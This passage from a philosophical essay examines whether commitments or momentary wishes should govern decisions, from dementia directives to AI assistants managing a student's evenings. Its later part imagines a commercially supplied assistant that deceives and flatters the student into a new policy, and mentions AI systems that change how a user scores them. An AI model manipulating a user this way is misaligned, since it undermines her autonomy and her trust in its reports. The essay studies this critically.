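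If autonomy requires a person to endorse her preferences, we also need to know when she must endorse them. Pettigrew points out that if she only has to endorse them while she has them, an addict may count as autonomous. If she must have endorsed them earlier, many people changed by parenthood would not count, because they would once have rejected the preferences they now have.

It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of her selves. One could say that both are autonomous, selves at particular times and persons over their lives. Pettigrew replies that a self may last for years, and that we would still need to know which kind of autonomy should prevail when the two kinds conflict. Suppose a gambler tells a casino to turn him away after he has lost a certain amount. If autonomy belongs to the whole person, he has managed his own life in a way he will mostly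 endorse, but if it belongs to each self, his sober self has taken an option away from the self at the poker table.

Korsgaard would choose the person, since we each have one body and one life to lead. That gives the gambler a reason to coordinate his choices over time, but it doesn't determine which choices to coordinate around. Bratman answers more definitely that a gambler whom the casino turns away, like Ulysses at the mast, isn't governing himself at that moment, so he isn't fully governing himself over time either. If someone decisively rejects an earlier plan, the plan gives way. Bratman quotes Sartre's remark that the old project sometimes "collapses into the past in the light of a new project."

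When a change is lasting and sincere, Bratman's theory generally favors the person's present standpoint. But that doesn't mean others may always ignore what her earlier self arranged. Whether they may depends partly on whether she has changed her mind or lost the ability to govern herself. This distinction applies differently to the three cases that follow.

### The Russian nobleman

Hedden's version of the Russian nobleman concerns political donations, but the version in Parfit's (1973) *Later selves and moral principles* concerns land. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her,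 "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and says that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit compares this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment, the friend can refuse him later without supposing that he has become someone else. But the middle-aged Russian is of sound mind, and most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. If so, his wife is free to consent.

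Parfit explains how she might still feel bound. On his view, the psychological connections that unite a person over time can be stronger or weaker, so she may think that the young man she married is gone and that her cynical husband is only his later self. Her promise then resembles a promise to someone who has died, because the person who could have released her from it no longer exists.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this reasoning undermines the young man's plan. Parfit also suggests that a person can bind only his present self by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has tried to give away someone else's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed too after roughly twenty years. If she is a new self, she never made the promise. And if her husband's loss of his ideals counts as a death, she is his widow, whereas the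 document requires the consent of his wife.

The last point is partly a joke, but Beck's main objection is strong. If the young and middle-aged men are one person, he can release his wife. If they are two, it is unclear what entitled the young man to dispose of the land. But if he had promised the land to the peasants, they would have a claim of their own, which neither he nor his wife could cancel.

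The distinction between losing capacity and changing one's mind largely settles whether the nobleman can release his wife from her promise. He can, because he still understands his old ideals and can explain why he no longer accepts them. But he may have changed his mind badly. In the 1984 version that Beck quotes, the young man describes the husband he fears becoming as "corrupted." If the older man read about failed land reforms and concluded that the gift would harm the peasants, he revised his commitment for a reason. If he simply got used to comfort, he could offer his younger self little justification, and his wife might think less of him even if she released him.

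### Advance directives in dementia

An advance directive tells doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer decide. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, who had severe dementia but was, according to a medical student, "one of the happiest people I have known." Dworkin then imagines that Margo had once signed a directive refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Suppose she now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably cure it.

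Dworkin would follow the directive. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values become a reality. An experiential interest, such as a past wish to enjoy playing with dolls, can't be satisfied once the enjoyment is no longer possible. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Dworkin thinks others can still serve a critical interest after the person has stopped caring about it. For example, it makes sense to preserve the boat a sailor loved after he dies. Margo's wish to avoid a life she considered undignified would remain her most important interest, even though she no longer understands it. Dworkin also argues that respecting her autonomy means respecting the decision she made while she could still make one.

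The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that doctors have to decide what to do for the patient in front of them and can't make Margo's past go better. She also thinks it is nonsense to claim that dignity or privacy affects the wellbeing of many patients with severe mental impairments. Dresser has suggested that dementia may change someone so much that the patient is no longer the person who wrote the directive. The writer would then have no authority over the patient's care, but this argument depends on a disputed theory of identity and doesn't apply to patients who keep much of their memory and personality.

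In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's framework but argues that people with dementia can still form critical interests. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second ability while leaving much of the first. Someone who forgets what she was doing a minute ago may still care deeply about her family and think it right to help others. Jaworska argues that such a person needs a carer who helps her live by her present values, and that these values should outweigh an earlier directive that conflicts with them.

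Franklin-Hall thinks both Dworkin and Jaworska give too much authority to one period of a person's life. He describes Ms. Bell, who used to think it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family. Now that she has advanced dementia, she happily gives them to neighbors and friends. When her daughter reminds her of her old wish, she makes a joke and changes the subject. Suppose she no longer understands why the heirlooms mattered but still cares about making others happy.

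| View | What counts in deciding what is good for Ms. Bell |
|---|---|
| Dworkin | Her old wish, if she no longer has a view of her life as a whole |
| Dresser | Only what she can still care about |
| Jaworska | Her present values, for as long as she can value or care about things |
| Franklin-Hall | Both her old wish, which she never revised, and her present pleasure in giving |

Franklin-Hall mainly objects that Jaworska's view makes old values stop mattering and then matter again. Suppose Ms. Bell still cares, in Jaworska's sense, about some things at 85 but about nothing at 88. Her wish about the heirlooms would then have no bearing on her interests at 85 but would matter again at 88. He thinks we should instead ask about her relation to that particular wish. If she can still understand it and has rejected it, she has revised it. If she can't understand it, she has lost it rather than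 revised it, and it may still count.

This fits the planning theory better than a general threshold does. Forgetting a policy is not the same as giving it up. But on Bratman's account, a policy gets its authority from guiding her deliberation and connecting what she does from one day to the next, and a forgotten policy no longer does either. It is more like the last thing she told us about the matter, which deserves some respect but isn't a standpoint from which she now governs herself.

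Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, is more reluctant to let the earlier self decide. He observes that dementia can make a person's beliefs about the consequences of her choices less reliable, and that others should help her with those, but it doesn't follow that her values are less legitimate. For twenty years he has helped run a club for adults with lifelong cognitive disabilities, where carers support members in pursuing their own ends without imposing different ones. He suspects that people dismiss the wishes of someone with dementia partly because they compare her with who she used to be. A former lawyer who now enjoys coloring pictures may once have been too busy to notice such pleasures.

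Pettigrew makes a partial exception for an estate. If a woman saved for decades to leave money to her family but later wants to leave it to a charity a carer has mentioned, her earlier selves may have a claim because of the sacrifices they made. He finds such a claim less plausible when a lifelong atheist asks for a priest or a lifelong vegetarian asks for meat, despite a directive to the contrary.

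His comparison with lifelong disability is helpful, but it leaves out that the members of his club have no earlier commitments they can no longer understand. If Ms. Bell had asked her daughter to look after the heirlooms because she feared she would forget why they mattered, ignoring her request would be disrespectful in a way that doesn't arise at the club. The daughter could keep the few objects her mother cared about most and let her give away the rest.

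Margo's doctors can't compromise in this way, because they must either give her antibiotics or not. Jaworska has argued that in such cases a person's present interest in surviving can outweigh her earlier interest in how her life story ends, because a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well. Dworkin would reply that Margo was entitled to judge that damage herself. Franklin-Hall sets such cases aside because life-and-death decisions raise further moral questions.

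Margo's contentment doesn't count as a change of mind about the directive, because she has clearly lost capacities. That doesn't necessarily mean the directive should prevail, since she can suffer or enjoy herself now and her earlier self won't experience either outcome. The case for treatment is strongest if she still values something, such as seeing the people who visit her. It is weaker if she only has pleasant moments, but her enjoyment is still a reason to treat her, and one that wouldn't apply to an unconscious patient.

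### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

Some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives while they are well between episodes of mania or depression. These directives describe the signs of an episode and ask clinicians to treat the writer when those signs appear, even if she refuses at the time. For example, a woman might ask to be admitted to hospital if she sleeps less than three hours a night for four nights and starts giving away her savings.

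The best reason to follow the directive is that the woman wrote it while she could assess her situation, drawing on what earlier episodes had done to her, and hasn't withdrawn it while well. She can also expect to recover and judge the result, which Margo can't. A vote among time-slices would often support the directive too, since she wants treatment before and after the episode. But if she were unwell for seven months of the year, a vote weighted by duration would go against it, even though the directive would be just as much her own.

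The distinction between losing capacity and changing one's mind is therefore more useful here than in dementia, provided others can tell which has happened. Suppose the woman signs her directive in March. If she rereads it in June while she is well and decides she would rather risk an episode than go back to hospital, she has changed her mind, and the directive should lapse. If she first objects in September, after four nights without sleep and convinced she needs no help, the directive was meant to cover that objection.

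The hardest case may be a woman who shows every sign listed in her directive but still answers a doctor's questions clearly. If she knows from five previous episodes that she sounds lucid just before she loses control, her directive gives the doctor reason to look more closely. But if he finds that she understands her situation, remembers why she wrote the directive and can explain why she now rejects it, she has not lost capacity in the way she asked him to guard against.

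## How could an AI assistant follow commitments instead of averaging preferences?

A doctor might consult a self-binding directive once in several years. An AI assistant that runs someone's calendar, orders her shopping and controls her television has to choose between her plans and her passing wishes many times a day, usually with little at stake. Suppose the student has such an assistant and has told it about her degree.

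### What her evenings reveal

Many AI systems learn what people want from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, in which the probability that a person picks an option *c* is proportional to e^(βU(*c*)), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If the student watches television on four evenings out of five and β is 1, the model implies that television has about 1.4 more utility for her than studying, because e^1.4 is about 4. It would imply the same about someone who made the same choices but had never thought of taking a degree.

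A system could allow for people making mistakes, but it would then have to work out which choices were mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem, or even rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to get as little as possible of what they want. So the assistant can't tell from the student's viewing history alone whether she prefers television or keeps failing to do what she prefers, but her resolution gives it additional evidence.

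Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. It works less well for an assistant that serves one person for years, because her preferences will change. If they change because she learns something, the assistant can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But people's preferences also drift, or people deliberately take up a new way of life, and then their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones. An assistant that serves whatever she currently prefers may shift or manipulate her preferences. Combining the preferences of her past, present and future selves is also a problem, because it is hard to decide how to weight them and because doing so ignores the practical unity that makes her a person, for which they cite Korsgaard.

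The point about weights is clearly right in the student's case, where television wins once the evening gets more than three-sevenths of the total weight. The argument for unity needs more support than they give it, since a weighted average is also a procedure for settling a person's conflicts. That argument is stronger when someone else does the averaging. The student has already settled how she will spend her evenings, so an assistant that recalculates the answer from her preferences replaces her procedure with its own.

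Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the normative ideal of a good assistant, meaning the standards people would hold someone in that role to. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person prefers, or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When she faces a hard choice between options that neither of them can rank, it helps her make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It understands that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm someone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer these as suggestions and think society should decide together what the ideal requires.

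On Tuesday evening, this ideal could support either reminding the student of her degree or leaving her alone. Her assistant would still need a way to tell her values from her requests and to decide when to speak.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, addresses the second of these needs. Ferreira argues that assistants that act without waiting for a request need a standing mandate, which is an authorization that the person can revoke. Under that mandate, the assistant has to decide each time whether to act, ask, keep watching, wait or do nothing. In one example, an assistant receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, but if the messages had reported that a child was on the way to hospital, they should have come first instead. Ferreira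 observes that the signals alone don't determine which should come first. A hierarchy of plans like the one Bratman describes could help to determine this, if the assistant knew the hierarchy. The paper offers a framework and reports no experiments.

### A record that she can correct

The assistant could keep an entry for each of the student's commitments.

| Part of the entry | The student's entry |
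|---|---|
| Commitment | Study on weekday evenings from seven to ten |
| Source | She told the assistant in September, without prompting |
| Scope | Term time only, and not when she is ill |
| Reasons | She wants to pass the June exam |
| Place in the hierarchy | Serves the degree, and gives way to family emergencies |
| Permission | Remind her once, keep the time free, never lock the television |
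| Latest sign that she holds it | She moved a Thursday shift in November |

The source matters because the assistant should trust what she said more than what it guessed from her behavior. The scope keeps it from telling her to study on Christmas Eve. If it knows her reasons, it can tell her when they no longer apply, for example if the university replaces the exam with an essay. The hierarchy lets it move tonight's chapter to Saturday without reopening her decision to pursue the degree.

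An entry could also record a self-governing policy. If the student doesn't want her wish for television to count when she decides how to spend an evening, the assistant shouldn't recommend a series at seven, even one she would love.

To judge whether a student still holds a commitment to study in the evenings, an assistant should look mainly at how she arranges her life. Trials of commitment devices suggest that signing up is weak evidence by itself. Asking her every evening whether she still wants to study would reopen the question her plan had settled, at the hour when she is most likely to give the wrong answer. When the assistant does ask, it should choose a quiet moment, such as the Sunday before a new term.

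An assistant can check its own planned messages constantly without harming the user, because the plans belong to the assistant. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, describes a user who mentions an interview the next day, so the assistant schedules a message wishing him luck. If the user then reports that the employer has cancelled the interview, a simple timer would still send the message. In Yang's design, the assistant checks every planned message against the latest context before sending it, and users can inspect and revoke pending messages. Yang also includes an optional limit on silence, after which the assistant must make contact even if it would otherwise wait. That might suit a companion, but a student reading chapter four doesn't need a message sent only to end a silence.

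When a request conflicts with an entry, the assistant could mention the plan once and let her choose between keeping it, skipping it tonight and changing it. Skipping should be a separate option from changing because a person who wants an evening off usually hasn't abandoned the plan. The assistant should raise a conflict early if it can, since a dinner invitation for next Tuesday is easier to think about on Friday than at the restaurant door. If two commitments conflict, as they did when the engineer's employer offered her a job abroad, the assistant can set out what she would give up by keeping each one, but it has no basis for picking one.

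She must also be able to change or delete an entry without giving a reason. She could ask for a delay, so that cancelling the study policy after 8 p.m. takes effect the next morning. She would still get her film tonight. The delay would protect only the policy, and she could remove it any morning.

### Three requests

The student's case can go at least three ways. In the first, she comes home tired on Tuesday and asks for television. In the second, she has thought for weeks about leaving the degree and asks the assistant to help her withdraw. In the third, she asks for television on an ordinary Tuesday, and the only evidence of a study plan is a remark she made two years ago.

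| Request | Obey the latest request | Average the slices | Follow commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, when tired | Play it | Depends on how finely we divide the evening | Mention the plan once, do as she decides, keep the policy for Wednesday |
| Withdrawal from the degree | Help her withdraw | Depends on how many future slices count | Confirm that she means it, help her withdraw, drop the plans that served the degree |
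| Television, two years after a single remark | Play it | Depends on whether the old preference has lasted | Play it without a reminder |

In the first case, an obedient assistant and one that follows commitments may both play the same film. The student isn't manic or confused at eight o'clock, and she never authorized the assistant to refuse. Like the midwife with a birth plan, the assistant may remind the student of her plan but may not hold her to it.

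The two assistants differ more in what they do when she hasn't asked for anything. The one that follows commitments books the plumber for Saturday instead of Tuesday night and doesn't start the next episode automatically. On Wednesday it has the textbook chapter ready, and it doesn't conclude from a month of lapses that she would like more television. If she watches on four of every five evenings over a thirty-week academic year, she will miss 120 of her 150 sessions, even though the assistant did nothing on any one evening that she would complain about.

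When an assistant averages her preferences, its advice on whether she should leave can depend on how many months it counts, which has nothing to do with her reasons. Suppose that for nine months she rated staying at 8 and leaving at 3, and that in the tenth month she rates staying at 3 and leaving at 8. If the assistant adds up one rating per month, staying wins by 75 to 35. If it also counts the next twelve months and predicts that her new view will last, leaving wins by 131 to 111. So an averaging assistant has to decide how far ahead to look before it can advise her, and it may hold her to the degree only because she changed her mind recently.

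An assistant that follows commitments has a simpler task, because a student's considered decision to withdraw replaces her old plan. The assistant should check once that she means it, especially if she can't undo it, and check more carefully if she asks at midnight after failing a test. It shouldn't demand a justification. Then it can cancel the reminders and library bookings, and ask what to tell her study partner, since she may have made them a promise. An obedient assistant would also be right to help her carry out a considered decision, but it would respond the same way to the midnight request.

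The old remark is hard to average because the result depends on whether she still has the old preference, which is what the assistant needed to find out. If the assistant has one slice from two years ago, with study at 8 and television at 5, and one from tonight, with study at 3 and television at 7, television wins by 12 to 11. If it assumes that she has felt the same way every morning since and adds this morning's slice, study wins by 19 to 17.

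Following commitments doesn't answer that question either, but it makes clear what evidence would. The student hasn't enrolled in anything, bought a book or kept an evening free. Her remark may have been a plan that she quietly dropped, or it may never have been a plan. Two years of silence don't prove she gave it up, since people rarely talk about policies they follow easily. Someone who stopped eating meat two years ago and mentioned it once would expect the assistant to remember when it ordered dinner, but that person's shopping since then would fit the remark, whereas nothing the student has done fits hers. The assistant can play the film, and either ask about the remark at a convenient time or let the entry expire.

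### Plans that belong to the machine

Researchers have studied for decades how an artificial agent should keep and drop plans, and in most of this work the plans are the agent's own. An early example, the design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, belongs to the tradition of belief-desire-intention agents, which store what they believe, what they want and what they have settled on doing.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, review this tradition and introduce their own contribution with a story about Bobby, a household robot. Bobby sets off to buy beer, meets his owner's partner, who tells him to clean the house, and then meets a friend who wants the snow cleared off a car. He finishes nothing, because he always turns to the newest request. After a software update he keeps his commitments but leaves each one until the last moment, so a delay on the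 way to the shop means that there is no dinner. After another update he puts his tasks in a schedule but can't rearrange it. When cleaning takes three hours from noon, he misses the two o'clock shopping trip and never recovers. His owner sends him back to the manufacturer.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave an influential formal account of intention in 1990, and a year later Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished several strategies of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent stops if it no longer has the goal. If the student's assistant were blindly committed to getting her a degree, it would keep booking library seats after she had left. A single-minded assistant would stop if the university closed the course, but not if she changed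 her mind. An open-minded one would stop when she changed her mind, but only if its goal was to help with whatever she was pursuing.

van Zee and colleagues model the agent's beliefs and intentions as a database that must stay coherent, so that the agent believes it could carry out all its intentions together. If Bobby intends to buy food and later learns that he has no money, he has to drop that intention, and with it his belief that he can cook tonight. This is a good way to keep the student's record in order. But the database accepts every new intention that the agent's reasoning hands to it and adjusts the rest to fit. Whether a tired request should count as a new intention is a question for the reasoning, which the theory takes as given.

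Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, asks when an agent should give up a plan that has gone wrong, for instance because an airline has cancelled a flight. The agent can repair the plan, make a new one or abandon the goal. Each changed action carries a penalty, because other people may have relied on the old plan. Suppose the best available plan is worth 100 points. Repairing the old plan subtracts 5 points for the repair itself and 10 for the worse result, and it changes 2 actions. Making a new plan subtracts 8 points and changes 10 actions. With no penalty for changes, the repair is worth 85 and the new plan 92. With a penalty of 1 point per change, the repair is worth 83 and the new plan 82, so the agent should keep a plan that it wouldn't choose from scratch.

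In Tewari's model, the best policy is to repair shallow damage and to replan or give up once the damage passes a threshold. The depth of the damage depends on which actions rely on others. If one action in an eight-action plan fails at random, the agent must recheck an average of 4.5 actions when each depends on the one before, 2.5 when the plan is two separate chains of four, and only 1 when the actions are independent. Tewari ran about 1.6 million numerical checks and found no violation of the propositions. These checks test the mathematics and don't show how an agent would behave with a real user.

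The model also implies that if replanning took no time or effort, an agent's only reason to keep a plan would be that others depend on it. Language models are making replanning easier. One of Bratman's two original reasons for planning, that deliberation takes time and effort, may therefore matter little to a fast assistant, which could redesign the student's week every minute. It still matters to the student, who has arranged her shifts around the timetable and would have to take in every new version. She may also care about carrying through what she decided, however easy replanning is. An assistant that considered only its own time and effort would underestimate how much stability she wants.

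*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) comes closer to the student's situation, because the user changes her mind while the agent is working. Chowdhury uses "commitments" for the agent's sub-goals and the results it has already obtained. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews too, all that work remains useful. If she says she would rather be near the airport, the location filter's results are out of date, and so are the rating filter's, which depend on them. An agent that considers the rating filter alone will wrongly keep its results, because her wishes about ratings haven't changed.

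Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule that looks only at each step's own requirement can always avoid both stale results and wasted work. Instead, a language model can be asked once what kind of change the user has made, and an ordinary program can trace the consequences. On 188 artificial plans, this method saved all the work that could be saved with each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the same models judged each step separately, they saved 28, 0 and 4 percent of that work, respectively. On a travel-planning benchmark, a perfect reading of the user's change reduced the work by 43 percent compared with starting again. The changes of mind came from templates and paraphrases, not from real users.

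The student's assistant should first work out whether she is taking an evening off, changing her timetable or leaving the degree, because its response depends on which she means. In the travel test, GPT-4o's remaining mistakes were all on versions of "that's more than I need", which it took for a change of preference when the user was asking for less of the same. Chowdhury counts these errors as safe because the agent only discarded work it could have reused. The same error would not be safe with a person's commitments. If the student said that three hours of study was more than she needed tonight and the assistant discarded the plan to take the June exam, she might miss the registration deadline.

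Even following a simple change of instructions was difficult for strong models in early 2026. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 web tasks, such as shopping or managing an online store, and interrupted them about 60 percent of the way through. Each interruption added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The table compares the results for added requirements with runs in which the model never received the new message but still had to satisfy it.

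| Model | Tasks completed with the message | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49 | 19 |
| Qwen3 | 44 | 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 14 |

When the message corrected a mistake, the models almost never succeeded without it, but Opus completed more than half the tasks within about fifteen actions of receiving it. When the message withdrew a detail, models that never saw it did much better than those that missed a correction, and the message mainly helped models finish sooner. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the percentages are probably out of date.

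A high score wouldn't show whether an assistant could tell a correction from a lapse, and better models won't remove this limitation. Zou and colleagues made each first request incomplete, mistaken or overloaded with detail, so the final version was always what the user really wanted. That is reasonable for a shopping task, but it means an assistant could get full marks by always obeying the latest message.

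### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers publish documents that describe how they want their assistants to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and the unstated standards she would expect an answer to meet. Claude should also respect her right to make decisions within her own life and give weight to her long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest."

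They apply reflective endorsement to reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills. That is close to following a commitment, because her earlier statement affects how Claude should treat a request today. If the student had told Claude she wanted to learn to write her own essays, and then asked it for a finished one the night before a deadline, Claude would have a reason to mention what she had said.

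Askell and colleagues also warn Claude against guessing too freely what users "really" want, and tell it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can say so but should try to do it the user's way. These instructions are consistent with mentioning the student's plan once and then doing as she decides. But Claude must still use judgment to balance immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing, and the instructions don't give settled plans special status, so two careful readers could disagree about whether Claude should remind the student at all.

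OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to customize the assistant, as far as was safe and feasible. OpenAI revised these guidelines on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized by five values: care, honesty and transparency, limiting harm, supporting human agency, and staying faithful to what people intend. OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

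According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves." A new subsection explains how the model should use past conversations and memories to interpret what a person intends and prefers. This matters most for the student because it lets the model consider a resolution from September when answering a request in November. None of the five values, as Newsroom America describes them, refers to what a person would endorse on reflection. The change may also be smaller than the new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

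The student's Tuesday is a fairly difficult case of this kind. Both companies want their models to look beyond the immediate request and to leave people in charge of their own lives. A record of her commitments would help a model do both, because she would have chosen the longer view herself.

### Paternalism, mistakes and privacy

The assistant will sometimes be wrong about what the student is committed to. Wallace's objection to Bratman suggests one way this could happen. If she keeps telling her father by email that she intends to become an accountant, an assistant that reads her email may record this as her ambition, even though she says it only to keep the peace. It would then steer her towards accountancy courses as if she were committed to that career.

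How sure the assistant needs to be that the student still holds the policy depends on what it is about to do. If a reminder is worth 10 to her when she still holds the policy and −2 when she doesn't, because it annoys her, it is worth giving when the chance that she holds the policy is above one in six. If locking the television is worth 12 when she still holds the policy but −40 when she has dropped it and is locked out, the assistant needs to be at least 77 percent sure. The numbers are invented, but under most changes to them, locking the television would still require more confidence than giving a reminder. This is a good reason to prefer light interventions that she can ignore.

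Even if the assistant were certain that she has a policy of studying, it would need her permission to enforce it by locking the television. People often want to keep a resolution themselves and would resent having someone else enforce it. She can give permission in advance, as the gambler does when he asks the casino to turn him away. The assistant is then following her instruction, within limits she set, rather than acting on its own view of what is good for her.

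A reminder can be paternalistic too, if she can't turn it off or if its tone makes her feel watched. Some people also do better without one. A student who plans every hour at work may need evenings that nobody manages. If she tells the assistant not to mention the degree after six, it should record that as one of her policies and follow it.

Against all this stands the cost of an assistant that serves every impulse. Askell and colleagues observe that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, and they give media designed to hold attention as an example. An obedient assistant could do the same without anyone intending it, since it would make giving in quicker than it has ever been and would never bring up the degree. Leaving the student alone with her latest request isn't neutral between her morning and evening wishes, because it removes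 the small delays, such as finding the remote control, that used to give the morning's plan a chance. (Its suggestions may also change what she wants, which is a further problem.)

Privacy limits how much the assistant can correct its mistakes. It has to read the student's calendar and messages, including what her friends wrote in confidence, to see whether she has moved a shift or turned down a dinner. So it can become more accurate about her commitments only by watching her more closely. The record would also be sensitive, because a list of what someone is trying to resist and the hours when she is weakest would be valuable to a company that sells television subscriptions.

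Ferreira separates the person who holds the mandate from the owner who keeps the system running, and the two may want different things. If a streaming company supplied the student's assistant, the company would profit whenever the assistant wrongly treated her evening off as a change of mind. She would need to be able to see each entry and the evidence for it, and to delete both. The assistant also doesn't need all the evidence it could collect. To keep her evenings free, it needs the times she is busy but not the reasons.

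## What if the assistant has influenced the commitments it follows?

An assistant that talks with the student every evening may also affect which policies she adopts. Suppose that by March, after months of talking with it, she has replaced her study policy with one of keeping weekday evenings for rest. She follows the new policy, likes it and would defend it. Normally that would be good evidence that the policy is hers. But if the conversations led her to adopt it, they may also have led her to approve of it.

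### Glad that they did it

Pettigrew imagines someone who is firmly opposed to adopting a child. His government wants him to adopt and covertly uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. Over the following months he comes to love the child. When he learns what the government did, he says he is happy about it, since he wouldn't have adopted otherwise.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular with governments, proposed an "as judged by themselves" test for cases like this. A nudge is acceptable if the people it influenced are happy with both the influence and their decision. The test works well when a government puts the flu shot at the top of a list, because people can see the list afterward and say whether they mind. The adoption campaign also passes, but it seems incompatible with the father's autonomy. Pettigrew credits L. A. Paul and Sunstein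 himself with identifying this problem, and leaves open whether a better test exists.

One repair is to separate the father's judgment of the outcome more sharply from his judgment of the methods. He can be glad to have the child and still object to the methods, just as a woman can be glad her parents met without being glad of the war that brought them together. We could ask whether he would want the government to use the same methods on his next decision. This helps unless the campaign also changed his opinion of such methods. The student has a similar difficulty, because she judges six months of pleasant evenings by preferences she formed during them.

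### One policy, two histories

Suppose the student's conversations could have gone one of two ways. In one, the assistant asked what she wanted the degree for, found accurate figures on graduates' earnings, and made the case for studying whenever she asked. In the other, a streaming company supplied the assistant, which praised every evening she took off, told her falsely that most people who study at night drop out, and never mentioned that her marks were improving. In both cases, by March she has the same policy and no other policy that opposes it.

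The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes internalist theories, on which only a person's present psychology matters, from externalist ones, on which her history matters too. Frankfurt's theory of identification is internalist, so the policy seems to count as hers in both cases. This is less absurd than it sounds, because everyone's commitments have causes. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and who starts wanting to paint only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Her wish to paint is still her own, even though the question helped create it.

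Frankfurt could add that satisfaction must rest on a person's understanding of her own condition, and that the streaming company's customer misunderstands hers. This addresses the false claim about dropouts but not the praise and the omissions, which might have been enough to influence her on their own.

The philosophers Alfred Mele and John Christman add further conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Mele requires that an autonomous person be able to reflect critically on her desires and change them as a result. He also thinks it matters whether an attitude bypassed her capacity to assess it, as brainwashing would. The student probably meets these conditions in both cases. She can still think her policy over, and the company's assistant influenced her through her own judgment, by giving her selective information. She would come closer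 to failing if she had become so used to thinking aloud with the assistant that she no longer examined anything without it.

For Christman, a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting, in a minimally rational way, on how she acquired it. This test separates the two cases better. If the student read the honest assistant's side of their conversations, she would probably keep her policy, but reading the other assistant's side would make her suspicious. The conversations may also exist in writing, which gives her an advantage over someone wondering how her parents shaped her.

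But few people would reread six months of evenings, and if she asks the assistant for a summary, it will be describing its own conduct. A transcript also doesn't show what the assistant left out. Christman's condition handles the adoptive father no better than Thaler and Sunstein's does, because he knows exactly how he came to want his child and doesn't reject the desire.

It would help to know what the person thought of this kind of influence before it began. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish second-order preferences from preferences about how one's preferences form. They cite an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't understand. In September the student could have told the assistant that it may argue with her openly about the degree but shouldn't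 flatter her out of it. The later conversations can't have produced that instruction, and she can still change her mind about the degree because the instruction only restricts how the assistant may persuade her.

She should be able to change this instruction too, but a change that gives the assistant more freedom to influence her deserves more care than one that gives it less.

### When the assistant changes how it is scored

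Designers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible over a series of steps. A reward function scores each action. Designers usually treat this function as fixed, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it depend on a person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because each action can change that state as well as the outside world, the system can change the standard by which the person judges its later actions.

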